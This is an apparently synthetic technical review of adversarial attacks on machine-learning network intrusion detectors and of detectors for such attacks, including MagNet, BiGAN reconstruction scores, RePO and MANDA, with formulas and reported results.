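# Detecting adversarial examples aimed at machine-learning network intrusion detection: reconstruction-error, manifold and decision-boundary detectors

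## How a learned intrusion detector is fooled, and where a second detector is placed

A network intrusion detection system monitors network traffic and raises an alert when some of it resembles an attack. Older systems compare traffic with signatures, which are patterns from known attacks. Others model normal traffic and flag departures from it. Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024) explain in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that signatures cause few false alarms but miss new attacks, while a model of normal traffic can catch new attacks but causes more false alarms. Developers increasingly use machine learning for intrusion detection, but a small, deliberate change to malicious traffic can make a learned model label it benign. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Some researchers retrain the model so that such changes stop working.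 Others leave the model as it is and add a separate detector that tests each input for signs of tampering.

### From packets to a label

Suppose an infected office computer sends five 200-byte packets to an outside server, one every tenth of a second. *MANDA*, a paper by Wang, Chen and colleagues on a detector of the same name, describes what usually happens next. A read-only monitor just inside the firewall reads the packets, and a feature extractor turns them into a list of numbers. A trained model, here called the intrusion model, labels the list benign or malicious. A malicious label triggers an alert to a management server.

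Intrusion detectors often can't use the contents of packets, because encryption hides the payload and inspecting every packet takes a great deal of computing power (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021, *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*). Many systems therefore give the model a numerical summary of each flow, meaning the packets that two endpoints exchange in one connection. For the five packets above, the summary would include a duration of 0.4 seconds, a mean packet length of 200 bytes and a mean time between packets of 0.1 seconds. Real summaries are longer. CICIDS2017, a public dataset of benign traffic and twelve kinds of attack, has 78 features per flow. NSL-KDD, an older dataset, has 41 entries per record, which preprocessing expands to 121 numbers. The set of all possible vectors of these numbers is the feature space.

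Intrusion models come in two main types. A supervised classifier learns from labelled flows. For a vector $x$ it computes a probability for each class, and the predicted label $c(x)$ is the class with the highest probability. The decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the highest probability. An anomaly scorer learns only from benign traffic and scores each flow by how unusual it is, so its boundary is a threshold on that score. *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (Saini, Chennamaneni and Sawyerr, 2024) describes the common version, which uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder learns to rebuild normal traffic, and a large reconstruction error (the distance between the input and the rebuilt copy) marks a likely intrusion.

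Some detectors of adversarial examples also use reconstruction error, and this is easy to confuse with its use in anomaly scoring. In an anomaly scorer, a large error means that a flow is unlike benign traffic, whereas in an adversarial-example detector it should mean that the flow is unlike any unaltered traffic, attacks included. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) involves both uses, since it uses reconstruction error to catch adversarial traffic aimed at an autoencoder.

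### What the attacker computes

Formally, an adversarial example is a vector

$$x' = x + \eta \quad \text{with} \quad c(x') \neq c(x),$$

where $x$ is a correctly labelled input and $\eta$ is a small change. The true class must stay the same. If the change turned an attack into harmless traffic, the benign label would be correct and nobody would have fooled anything. The usual case is a malicious flow that passes as benign, but an attacker can also alter benign flows so that they set off alerts and waste the defenders' time.

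Calling a perturbation small requires a measure of distance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three in common use. The $L_0$ distance counts the features that changed, $L_2$ is straight-line distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single feature. The paper studies images, where these distances roughly match what a person would notice. People don't look at flow vectors that way, so the limits for traffic need another basis.

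Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation for why a small change can be enough. They started from a linear model with weights $w$, where adding a change $\eta$ to the input shifts the output by $w^\top \eta$. If the attacker moves each of $n$ features by $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The shift therefore grows with the number of features, even though each feature changes only slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

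Three attacks recur in tests of detectors:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies that idea in one step. It sets $x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$, where $J$ is the loss, a measure of how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on the true label $y$.
- The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats FGSM in small steps and clips the result after each one, so that it stays within $\epsilon$ of the original. Projected gradient descent (PGD) also takes repeated steps and projects the result back into an allowed region, and Wang and colleagues treat the two as essentially the same attack.
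- The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) searches for the smallest change that works. It minimises $\lVert x'-x\rVert + c\cdot\max\{\max_{i\neq t} f_i(x') - f_t(x'),\, -\kappa\}$, where $f_i$ is the model's score for class $i$, $t$ is the label the attacker wants and $c$ weighs the two terms against each other.

The constant $\kappa$ in the last formula matters for detection because it controls how far the attack moves an example past the decision boundary. At $\kappa = 0$, the attack can stop just past the boundary. With a larger $\kappa$, it continues until the target label leads by that margin, which requires a larger change but leaves the example deeper inside the wrong class.

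### How much the attacker knows

All three attacks need the gradient of the loss, and computing it requires the model's weights. An attacker with white-box access has both the architecture and the weights. An attacker with black-box access has neither, but can send inputs and try to learn how the model labels them. Grey-box access is in between, and its definition varies. Wang and colleagues use the term for an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights and can query the model, while Apruzzese and colleagues use it for any partial knowledge, such as a few of the features.

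An attacker without the target model's weights can train a surrogate, a model that imitates the target, and compute adversarial examples against it in the hope that they transfer to the target. How well they transfer varies between models. Wang and colleagues built examples against a small neural network and tested them on five other models. The FGSM examples cut the accuracy of logistic regression from 89% to 15%, but that of a decision tree only from 84% to 79%.

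Black-box probing is harder on a network than the definition suggests. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (Alatwi and Morisset, 2021) describes an attacker who changes a few features, waits to see whether an acknowledgement comes back, and adjusts the next attempt. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt that this is often possible, because alerts go to the administrators' console, where the attacker cannot read them, and every probe adds suspicious traffic. They allow for exceptions where the system blocks traffic automatically, the attacker has gained access to its logs, or the target runs a commercial product that the attacker can buy and test. In the attacks they consider most realistic, the attacker changes real traffic, knows some of the features, and has no feedback or access to the training data.

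White-box tests are still useful because a defence that survives the best-informed attacker should survive weaker ones. Adding a detector means that an attacker's knowledge of both the intrusion model and the detector matters. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues give the attacker white-box access to the intrusion model but only black-box access to the detector. The attacker optimises against the intrusion model alone. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the detector to try to defeat both systems, so a high detection rate against non-adaptive attacks may not carry over to it.

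### Why a vector is not yet an attack

The attacks above output a vector, but an attacker has to send packets. The traffic space, which many papers call the problem space, is the set of packet sequences that someone can send. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) write the extractor as a function $\varphi$ from real objects to vectors. They note that $\varphi$ usually has no inverse, so an attacker who has found a good $x'$ cannot directly compute the object that produces it. Their experiments used Android apps, but the same difficulty arises with the five packets.

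An attack might call for a five-packet flow to last 0.6 seconds instead of 0.4. In feature space, the attacker changes only the duration. But five packets with a mean spacing of 0.1 seconds always last 0.4 seconds, so no packet sequence matches the new vector. To get the longer duration, the attacker must delay some packets, which raises the mean spacing to 0.15 seconds and lowers the packet rate. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unplanned changes side-effect features. They may help the attacker or push the flow back over the boundary. Even an achievable vector does not determine which packets to send, because many different spacings share the same duration and mean.

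The altered traffic must also still carry out the attack. If the attacker slows a flood of requests too much, it no longer overwhelms the target. The traffic must stay within hard limits as well, such as the 64-kilobyte maximum for a TCP packet that Apruzzese and colleagues mention. An attacker could change the feature vector directly only by taking over the extractor, and someone with that much control has simpler ways to avoid an alert.

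Much of the research still runs the attack in feature space, but under rules meant to keep the result realistic. Wang and colleagues fix the features that carry an attack's function, such as the port and the protocol, keep every value in its valid range, cap the change to each remaining feature and adjust correlated features together. The rules weaken the attacks without stopping them. On NSL-KDD, the intrusion model's accuracy fell from 90.64% to zero under unrestricted CW, and to 42.68% when changes were capped at 5% of each feature's range. Wang and colleagues admit that an example which follows all the rules may still be invalid or lose its function. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reported a similar problem with attacks that do alter packets, since those existing at the time included no check that the malicious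 function survived.

### Two questions about every flow

The intrusion model classifies traffic as benign or malicious, while the detector checks whether someone has altered the traffic to fool that model. An undisguised attack is malicious but unaltered, so the detector should let it through and leave it to the intrusion model. Wang and colleagues accordingly count both benign and malicious traffic as clean if it has no adversarial changes.

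| Flow | Correct label from the intrusion model | Correct result from the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and benign | Benign | Pass |
| Clean and malicious | Malicious | Pass |
| Malicious, altered to look benign | Malicious | Flag |
| Benign, altered to look malicious | Benign | Flag |

The second row is the one to look for in any evaluation. If the clean half of a test set holds only benign flows and the other half holds altered attacks, a detector that flags every attack, altered or not, gets a perfect score even if it cannot recognise tampering.

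Wang and colleagues describe their detector, MANDA, as sitting in front of the intrusion model and rejecting adversarial examples before the model receives them. However, both of MANDA's scores use the model's output, either for the flow itself or for noisy copies of it, so the model still has to run and the system can only withhold its label. A detector that needs only the feature vector, such as a plain reconstruction test, can run before the model, or beside it with a later step that combines the two results. A detector placed after the model could check only flows labelled benign, since those are the ones an evading attacker cares about. This saves work but does not cover the case in the last row of the table.

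Some designs have no separate detector. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, trains one combination of models to assign three labels: normal, attack and adversarial. In tests with examples transferred from a surrogate model, this cut the average share of adversarial examples that passed as normal from 0.41 to 0.03. However, training requires adversarial examples, and Alatawi notes that defences of this type may work best on attacks similar to those used in training. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) layers an autoencoder with a stacking classifier, which merges the outputs of several models, but it aims to find malicious traffic rather than to detect adversarial examples.

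What happens to a flagged flow depends on whether the system only monitors traffic or also blocks it. A passive monitor cannot stop traffic, so "rejecting" a flow there can only mean withholding the benign label and sending the flow to an analyst. In a system that blocks traffic automatically, the flag can end the connection, which disconnects a legitimate user if the flag is mistaken.

### What a detector can measure

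Most detectors rely on the manifold hypothesis, which is that real data lie on or near a region of the feature space with far fewer dimensions, called the manifold, much as points in a room might all lie on one tilted sheet. The five packets described earlier are a small example. A flow's duration always equals the mean time between packets multiplied by one less than the number of packets, so every real flow lies on the surface described by that equation. Less exact regularities, such as the typical packet sizes of a web session, narrow the region further. Benign traffic and each kind of attack may have their own manifolds.

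One group of detectors measures reconstruction error. A generative model learns to reproduce clean traffic, and it should reproduce an altered input poorly. This assumes that the alteration moves the flow off the manifold of clean traffic and that the model fails to reconstruct inputs that lie there. An attack that overwrites numbers in a vector will often break exact relations like the one above, which makes it easy to catch. Packets that were actually sent can never break these relations, so an attacker who works in traffic space avoids the most obvious sign of tampering, and the detector has to rely on regularities that hold less strictly.

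Another approach compares the intrusion model's label with the classes of the clean flows nearest to the input, and treats a mismatch as a sign of an adversarial example. Wang and colleagues reason that an altered attack must keep the essential properties of an attack, so it should stay close to other malicious flows even when the model labels it benign. They add that a flow that moved all the way to the benign manifold would no longer be an attack. This last claim is questionable, because flow statistics record the timing and size of packets but not what the packets do. A flow could in principle keep its function while its statistics come to resemble those of ordinary browsing. The detector's reliability depends heavily on how often attackers can achieve this, which has to be determined by experiment.

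The remaining signal is closeness to the decision boundary. Attacks that look for the smallest change tend to stop soon after crossing the boundary, so a little random noise should flip the label of an adversarial example more often than that of a clean input. This works only if few clean flows lie near the boundary and the attacker wants the smallest change. The constant $\kappa$ in the CW attack relaxes the second condition by letting the attacker push the example further past the boundary.

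### How to score a detector

Each of these tests gives an input a score, and the detector flags inputs that score above a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial examples it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs, benign or malicious, it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Here both rates describe the detector, although papers also use these terms for the intrusion model, where a positive is an attack. For each of the separate tests inside MANDA, Wang and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores of clean data, which fixes that test's false-positive rate at about 5% as long as later traffic resembles that data.

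The AUC is the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate across all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the thresholds a defender would use. On NSL-KDD, MANDA's boundary test reached an AUC of 0.934 against BIM, but at a false-positive rate of 5% it caught only 27.91% of the adversarial examples. It needed a false-positive rate of 15% to catch 98.62%. On a real network, where adversarial examples are rare among a very large number of clean flows, even a 5% rate produces many false alarms.

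## Reconstruction error: MagNet and the bidirectional GAN detector

A detector based on reconstruction error learns only from clean data, so the defender doesn't have to guess which attack will come. Meng and Chen (2017) chose this approach mainly for that reason when they designed MagNet, a defence for image classifiers. Earlier detectors had learned from adversarial images and worked poorly when the attacker changed the method or its settings. MagNet uses an autoencoder to model clean images and treats distance from them as a sign of tampering. Researchers later applied the same idea to network traffic, replacing the autoencoder with a generative adversarial network.

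### MagNet's two tests

The first test passes an image $x$ through an autoencoder, written $ae$, and measures the reconstruction error

$$E(x) = \lVert x - ae(x) \rVert_p .$$

With $p=1$, the reconstruction error is the sum of the absolute differences across all pixels. With $p=2$, it is the straight-line distance, which gives more weight to a few large differences. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Meng and Chen ran one test with each value of $p$ and set each threshold to flag at most 0.1% of a held-out set of clean images.

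A very small change can fool a classifier while barely raising the reconstruction error. The second test therefore runs the classifier twice, on the input and on its reconstruction. A clean input and its reconstruction are nearly identical, so the classifier should give them nearly the same probabilities. Rebuilding an adversarial example tends to remove part of the change that fooled the classifier, and the probabilities shift. MagNet measures the shift by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If the classifier gives class $k$ the probability $p_k$ for the input and $q_k$ for the reconstruction, and $m_k$ is the average of the two, the divergence is

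$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \Big( p_k \ln\tfrac{p_k}{m_k} + q_k \ln\tfrac{q_k}{m_k} \Big).$$

Suppose an intrusion model gives a flow a 0.9 probability of being benign. The divergence is about 0.0005 if the model gives the reconstruction a probability of 0.88, and about 0.28 if it gives 0.2.

The divergence is almost zero when the classifier is nearly certain of the same label both times. Meng and Chen therefore divided the classifier's raw scores by a constant (10 in one version of the test and 40 in another) before converting them to probabilities, which brings out differences that near-certainty would otherwise hide.

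MagNet also tries to repair images that pass its tests. It gives the classifier the reconstruction instead of the original, which is meant to remove any remaining tampering. The published success rates are the share of adversarial examples that MagNet either flags or labels correctly, so they are not true-positive rates. On MNIST, the success rate was above 99% for nine of ten attack settings. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, it ranged from 76.3% to 100%, and the classifier's accuracy on clean images fell from 90.6% to 86.8%. Some of the attacks were too weak to be informative. For example, the undefended classifier was still correct 96.8% of the time under the mildest FGSM setting on MNIST.

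The CIFAR-10 experiments with the CW attack are more useful because Meng and Chen varied $\kappa$, which controls how far the examples lie past the decision boundary. The reconstruction tests flagged more examples as $\kappa$ rose, whereas a test of closeness to the boundary should flag fewer. The two kinds of test therefore have different weaknesses, which is a reason to combine them.

### How MagNet failed

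Meng and Chen reported that the defended classifier's accuracy fell to almost zero when the attacker knew the autoencoder's weights and attacked the autoencoder and classifier as a single network. They proposed training eight autoencoders and picking one at random for each input. Adversarial examples made against one autoencoder rarely worked on another, and accuracy stayed above 80%. This experiment left out the detectors because the standard CW attack could handle only one network at a time.

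Later the same year, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, defeated the random choice as well. Their attacker, who knew MagNet's design but not its weights, trained 32 autoencoders and searched for changes that would fool the classifier after reconstruction by any of them, while keeping the reconstruction errors below the threshold. The resulting images also fooled the defender's MagNet in 99% of cases on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average $L_2$ change rose only from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

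An attacker may be able to evade MagNet without knowing it is there. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes attacks optimised only against the undefended classifier. Ordinary CW examples failed to get past MagNet, but examples from an attack that also limits the $L_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute changes to the input, succeeded. MagNet's success against CW therefore depended partly on the kind of change CW makes, even though MagNet was trained without using any attack.

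Both defeats involved images, where an attacker can set every pixel independently. An attacker who has to send packets has less freedom, which may make a reconstruction test harder to evade but does not make its underlying assumption true. Meng and Chen acknowledged that their results might be partly due to the weakness of the attacks available at the time.

MagNet's definition of an adversarial example also fits traffic less well than images. The classifier must get the input wrong, and the input must be one that would not occur naturally. Natural inputs that the classifier gets wrong count as ordinary errors. This makes sense for photographs, but a network attacker gains just as much from a perfectly natural-looking flow that the intrusion model labels benign. A detector that measures distance from natural data cannot be expected to flag that flow.

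### From an autoencoder to a bidirectional GAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns the distribution of its training data by training two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns a random vector $z$, called a code, into artificial data. The discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an input is real. Training alternates between adjusting $D$ to separate real from generated data and adjusting $G$ to make that separation harder. If training ends with a discriminator that does no better than chance, the generated data have the same distribution as the real data.

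An ordinary GAN cannot directly reconstruct an input $x$, because it has no component that computes a code $z$ for which $G(z)$ is close to $x$. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery* (Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues, 2017) introduced AnoGAN, which searches for the code by gradient descent, starting again for every input. This slow search may be acceptable for finding signs of disease in retina scans, AnoGAN's original use, but it is a serious drawback on a busy network.

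Donahue, Darrell and Krähenbühl (2016), in *Adversarial Feature Learning*, had already described a faster alternative, the bidirectional GAN or BiGAN. It adds an encoder $E$ that learns to compute codes from data. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The encoder receives a real input $x$ and computes its code, which gives the pair $(x, E(x))$.
2. The generator receives a random code $z$ and computes artificial data, which gives the pair $(G(z), z)$.
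3. The discriminator receives pairs of both kinds and estimates the probability that each came from the encoder.
4. The training procedure adjusts $D$ to improve these estimates, and adjusts $E$ and $G$ to make them worse.

The corresponding objective is

$$\min_{G,E}\,\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x, E(x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z), z)\big)\big].$$

The BiGAN learns to reconstruct $x$, even though no step in this procedure compares $x$ with its reconstruction, $G(E(x))$, because the discriminator classifies pairs of data and codes. Suppose the encoder gives $x$ the code $z$, but the generator turns $z$ into something other than $x$. The pair $(x, z)$ can then only have come from the encoder, and a perfect discriminator will identify it. The encoder and generator can prevent this only if each inverts the other. Donahue and colleagues proved that at the optimum $G(E(x))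 = x$ for almost all real data. After training, a reconstruction takes one pass through the encoder and one through the generator.

The proof applies to the optimum, which training may never reach. In experiments on standard image datasets, Donahue and colleagues found that the two networks were approximate inverses but rarely exact ones. *Theoretical limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) also argues that the encoder can map images to random noise extracted from them instead of to meaningful codes. An autoencoder avoids part of this problem because its training minimises reconstruction error directly. *Anomaly Detection by Leveraging Incomplete Anomalous Knowledge with Anomaly-Aware Bidirectional GANs* (2022) tries to improve the bidirectional GAN's reconstructions by adding a discriminator that learns to tell an input paired with itself from an input paired with its reconstruction.

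If a detector reconstructs clean flows poorly, the defender has to set a high error threshold to avoid false alarms. Small alterations then go undetected because their reconstruction errors fall below the threshold.

### The combined score

Peng, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection System with GAN*, use a BiGAN to protect an intrusion model. They train it on normal samples, then calculate each input's reconstruction error and what they call the discriminator matching error. The system removes inputs it identifies as adversarial. The abstract describes this design but gives no formula, dataset, attack or detection rate, so on its own it is not evidence that the detector works.

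The usual way to combine the two quantities comes from earlier work on anomaly detection. Zenati, Foo and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient GAN-Based Anomaly Detection*, defined the score

$$A(x) = \alpha L_G(x) + (1-\alpha) L_D(x),$$

where $L_G(x) = \lVert x - G(E(x)) \rVert_1$ is the reconstruction error and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. They adapted it from a similar weighted sum in AnoGAN and used $\alpha = 0.9$. The discriminator term $L_D$ has two versions. One is large when the discriminator gives the pair $(x, E(x))$ a low probability of being real. The other, feature matching, takes the values in the discriminator's last hidden layer for the input and for its reconstruction, and adds up the absolute differences. The name "discriminator matching error" suggests that Peng and colleagues used something close to feature matching.

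A small invented example shows how the score works. Suppose a flow has three features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An ordinary benign flow has the values (0.2, 0.5, 0.1), and the BiGAN rebuilds it as (0.25, 0.45, 0.15). The reconstruction error is

$$|0.2-0.25| + |0.5-0.45| + |0.1-0.15| = 0.15.$$

A disguised attack has the values (0.2, 0.9, 0.1). The BiGAN's training data rarely contained such a high second value together with the other two, so it reconstructs the attack as (0.3, 0.5, 0.15). The error is $0.1 + 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.55$, and most of it comes from the second feature. If the discriminator terms are 0.2 for the benign flow and 0.8 for the attack, the combined scores with $\alpha = 0.9$ are 0.155 and 0.575, which a threshold of 0.3 separates.

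With $\alpha = 0.9$, the discriminator term contributes little in this example. It can matter more when every feature is close to its reconstruction but the combination is unusual, because the discriminator evaluates the features jointly. The choice of score is important. *Training a Bidirectional GAN-based One-Class Classifier for Network Intrusion Detection* (2022) identifies the criterion for calling an input anomalous as the difficult part of GAN-based detection.

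Zenati and colleagues tested both versions of the score on KDD99, an older dataset of network records. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged records that are true anomalies with the share of anomalies that the system flags. The version based on the discriminator's probability reached 0.937 and the feature-matching version reached 0.906, but results varied enough between runs that the difference could be due to chance. The BiGAN was also much faster than AnoGAN, taking 2.7 milliseconds per batch instead of 2,578.

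Attacks make up most of KDD99, so Zenati and colleagues reversed the usual roles by training the model on attacks and treating normal traffic as the anomaly. *Fence GAN* (2019) does the same. The F1 scores therefore measure how well the model picks out benign records after learning attacks. They don't show how well it would detect new attacks on a network of mostly benign traffic. Zenati and colleagues also flagged the 20% of records with the highest scores, a cut-off that depends on knowing roughly how common anomalies are in the test data. The tests included no adversarial examples.

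### What the model learns as normal

In the worked example, the detector had to separate a benign flow from a disguised attack. It must also pass an undisguised attack without flagging it, because that traffic is malicious but has not been adversarially altered. Suppose a flood of requests has the values (0.9, 0.1, 0.8), and a BiGAN trained only on benign traffic rebuilds it as (0.4, 0.4, 0.3). The reconstruction error is $0.5 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.3$, more than twice that of the disguised attack. Any threshold low enough to flag the disguised attack will also flag the flood.

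This ordering is likely to be common, because an evading attacker changes a malicious flow until the intrusion model labels it benign, and the change will often bring the flow closer to benign traffic. A model trained only on benign traffic would then reconstruct the altered flow more accurately than the original. Its reconstruction error is then an ordinary anomaly score, which doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with the flow.

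A defender who only wants to stop bad traffic may not mind, since both attacks raise an alert. But the system is then a second intrusion detector and should be compared with other intrusion detectors.

Peng and colleagues' abstract doesn't make clear whether the "normal samples" in their training data include ordinary attacks or only benign traffic. Meng and Chen use "normal" for any naturally occurring input of any class, which would include ordinary attacks, but in intrusion detection the word usually means benign. Peng and colleagues contrast normal samples with adversarial ones, which fits the broader meaning.

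Training on all clean traffic, including attacks, fits the task better but also has drawbacks. The defender needs a representative collection of attacks, and a new kind of attack will probably have a large reconstruction error, so the detector may report it as tampering. The model must also reconstruct benign and malicious flows equally well. A flexible model that does this may also accurately reconstruct flows that lie between the two groups, as many evading flows do.

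### When the model rebuilds too much

A model trained only on benign traffic may still reconstruct attacks too well. Hashemi and Keller (2020), in *Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, call this over-generalisation. Training minimises reconstruction error on benign traffic but does nothing to keep it high on other traffic, and a network with enough capacity can learn to copy almost any input. Benign and malicious flows then receive similar scores.

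Their remedy, Reconstruction from Partial Observation (RePO), hides part of each input and makes the network fill in the rest. During training, RePO multiplies each input $x_i$ entry by entry with a random mask $r_i$ of zeros and ones. On average, 75% of the entries in a mask are zero. The network $F$ receives the masked input, and training minimises its error on the complete one:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert F(x_i \odot r_i) - x_i \rVert_2^2 .$$

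Because a mask hides some of the features, the network can't just copy its input and has to learn how features depend on each other. If the mask hides a flow's duration but leaves the number of packets and their mean spacing visible, the network can calculate the duration. If it hides the packet sizes, the network has to fill in sizes typical of benign flows with similar timing, so an attack with unusual packet sizes produces a large error. Hashemi and Keller argue that this also makes evasion harder, because an attack that starts further above the threshold needs a larger change to get below it.

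A single mask may happen to hide the features needed to rebuild a benign flow, causing a false alarm. A second version, RePO+, therefore scores each input under 100 different masks. It divides the scores into five equal groups and adds up the lowest score from each group. Only one network needs training, and the flow-based version handled 17,550 flows per second on a single graphics processor.

RePO is an anomaly scorer that serves as the intrusion model itself and does not try to separate altered attacks from unaltered ones. Its results are relevant because Hashemi and Keller compared it with the BiGAN of Zenati and colleagues. They trained each system on a day of benign traffic from CICIDS2017 and tested it on the following four days, leaving out web attacks, which are visible only in packet contents. They also tested DAGMM, which scores flows with a Gaussian mixture, and Kitsune, which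 scores packets. They ran Kitsune with a Gaussian mixture instead of its usual autoencoders. In the table, the false-positive rate is the share of benign traffic that the system labels malicious.

| System | Unit scored | Unaltered attacks detected, at 1% false positives | Altered attacks detected, at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| RePO+ | Flow | 25.49% | 47.02% |
| BiGAN | Flow | 15.05% | 35.74% |
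| DAGMM | Flow | 4.91% | 35.19% |
| RePO+ | Packet | 34.77% | 62.07% |
| Kitsune with a Gaussian mixture | Packet | 0.44% | 16.62% |

The percentages are averages across eleven kinds of attack. The last two columns can't be compared with each other because Hashemi and Keller raised the false-positive rate for the altered attacks. They did this because, at 1%, the other systems detected so few of the original attacks that few needed disguising.

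The BiGAN's 15.05% is very different from the F1 of 0.937 on KDD99. This test used newer data, treated attacks rather than normal traffic as the anomalies, and set a strict limit on false alarms. A score that misses most undisguised attacks under these conditions is a weak basis for an intrusion detector. The experiment did not test whether the score would be better at recognising tampering if the BiGAN were trained on all clean traffic.

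RePO+ did better than the other systems in both settings, and the attacks were more realistic than most. Hashemi and Keller assumed the attacker had a full copy of the system, including its weights. They altered packets by changing delays, splitting packets and injecting fake ones that the monitor would process but the victim would not. Among the packet-based systems, these changes reduced the average detection rate of RePO+ by 2.36% and that of Kitsune by 26.74%.

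Part of this robustness comes from the random masks. An attacker can test a change against a local copy, but the deployed system will draw different masks and may return a higher score. MagNet chose its autoencoder at random for a similar reason, and Carlini and Wagner overcame this by attacking many copies at once. An attacker could try the same approach against RePO+ by looking for changes that work across many draws of the masks. Hashemi and Keller's procedure for packets does not test this attack, because it accepts a change as soon as it fools the local copy.

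Delayed packets still obey exact relations such as the one between duration and spacing, so masking also can't reveal the delay through those relations. RePO can detect the delay only when the altered timing is unusual for benign traffic.

### Diffusion models and narrower tests

Some newer work replaces GANs with diffusion models, which learn to generate realistic data by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. One defensive use is adversarial purification, in which a generative model removes the attacker's changes before classification, as MagNet's reconstruction step was meant to do. The 2026 survey *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* describes purification as a potential direction for intrusion detection.

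A better generative model may not be enough to make purification secure. In the paper that defeated MagNet, Carlini and Wagner also attacked APE-GAN, which uses a GAN to restore adversarial images. They included the restoring network in the attack's calculations and succeeded every time. Restoration increased the distortion it was meant to remove, with the average distance from the original images rising from 4.3 to 5.8.

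Attackers can use diffusion models too. *NetDiffuser* (2026) uses one to generate adversarial traffic, which can make reconstruction tests less effective because the more closely an altered flow follows the distribution of real traffic, the less likely a model of that traffic is to reconstruct it poorly. Another detection method keeps the autoencoder but measures its error only on chosen packet fields, so that averaging over all fields doesn't hide a small change in one.

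## MANDA's manifold test: comparing the classifier with the input's neighbours

A reconstruction test measures how far a flow lies from clean data, so it tends to miss an altered attack that still resembles some kind of clean traffic. MANDA's manifold test could catch such a flow because it checks whether the flow lies near known data of the class that the intrusion model assigned to it. A flow that the model labels benign but that lies among known attacks is suspicious, even if it looks like an ordinary attack.

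Wang and colleagues presented MANDA at a conference in 2021, with traffic results on NSL-KDD. A longer journal version followed in 2023 and added CICIDS2017. The name stands for "manifold and decision boundary", and the detector combines the manifold test with a separate test of closeness to the boundary.

### Why an altered attack might stay near other attacks

Let $x'$ be a malicious flow that an attacker has altered so that the intrusion model labels it benign. Wang and colleagues assume that $x'$ keeps the "essential property" of its true class, and infer that it cannot fully resemble benign traffic. It should therefore lie in or near the manifold of malicious flows, even though it is on the benign side of the decision boundary.

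This can happen because training only requires the boundary to separate the two groups of flows, and doesn't fix where it runs through the empty space between them. If the boundary runs close to the malicious flows, a small change is enough to move one of them across it.

Wang and colleagues distinguish two cases:

- In Case A, $x'$ is close to the malicious manifold and far from the benign one. This is common where the two manifolds are fully separate.
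- In Case B, $x'$ is close to both, because the manifolds lie near each other or overlap.

Both cases can occur with the same intrusion model, at different parts of its boundary. Wang and colleagues rule out the other positions, arguing that a flow near only the benign manifold, or far from both manifolds, has lost its essential property and is not a successful adversarial example. By the same argument, benign flows altered to set off alerts should stay near other benign flows.

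Crecchi, Bacciu and Biggio (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, expected adversarial images to lie off the manifold of natural images. They mapped the values inside an image classifier to two or three dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to preserve relative distances. On MNIST, the map separated adversarial images from natural ones only when its training data included adversarial images. MANDA's manifold test only needs $x'$ to lie near clean data of a different class from the one the classifier assigns it, so the test can work from clean data alone.

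### Does a working attack have to stay nearby?

The inference that a modified input is still near other attacks because it is still an attack is more plausible for some attacks than for others. It is more plausible for a denial-of-service flood, which works by opening many connections. Several features in NSL-KDD count recent connections, so they measure something the attack depends on.

Wang and colleagues took 200 denial-of-service flows from that dataset and let the attack change only six of the 41 features, including the connection's duration, the bytes sent by the source and several connection counts. Of the altered flows, 51 evaded the intrusion model. The successful changes included longer durations and fewer connections per second. An attacker who kept going until the traffic looked ordinary would probably no longer have a working flood, as the argument implies.

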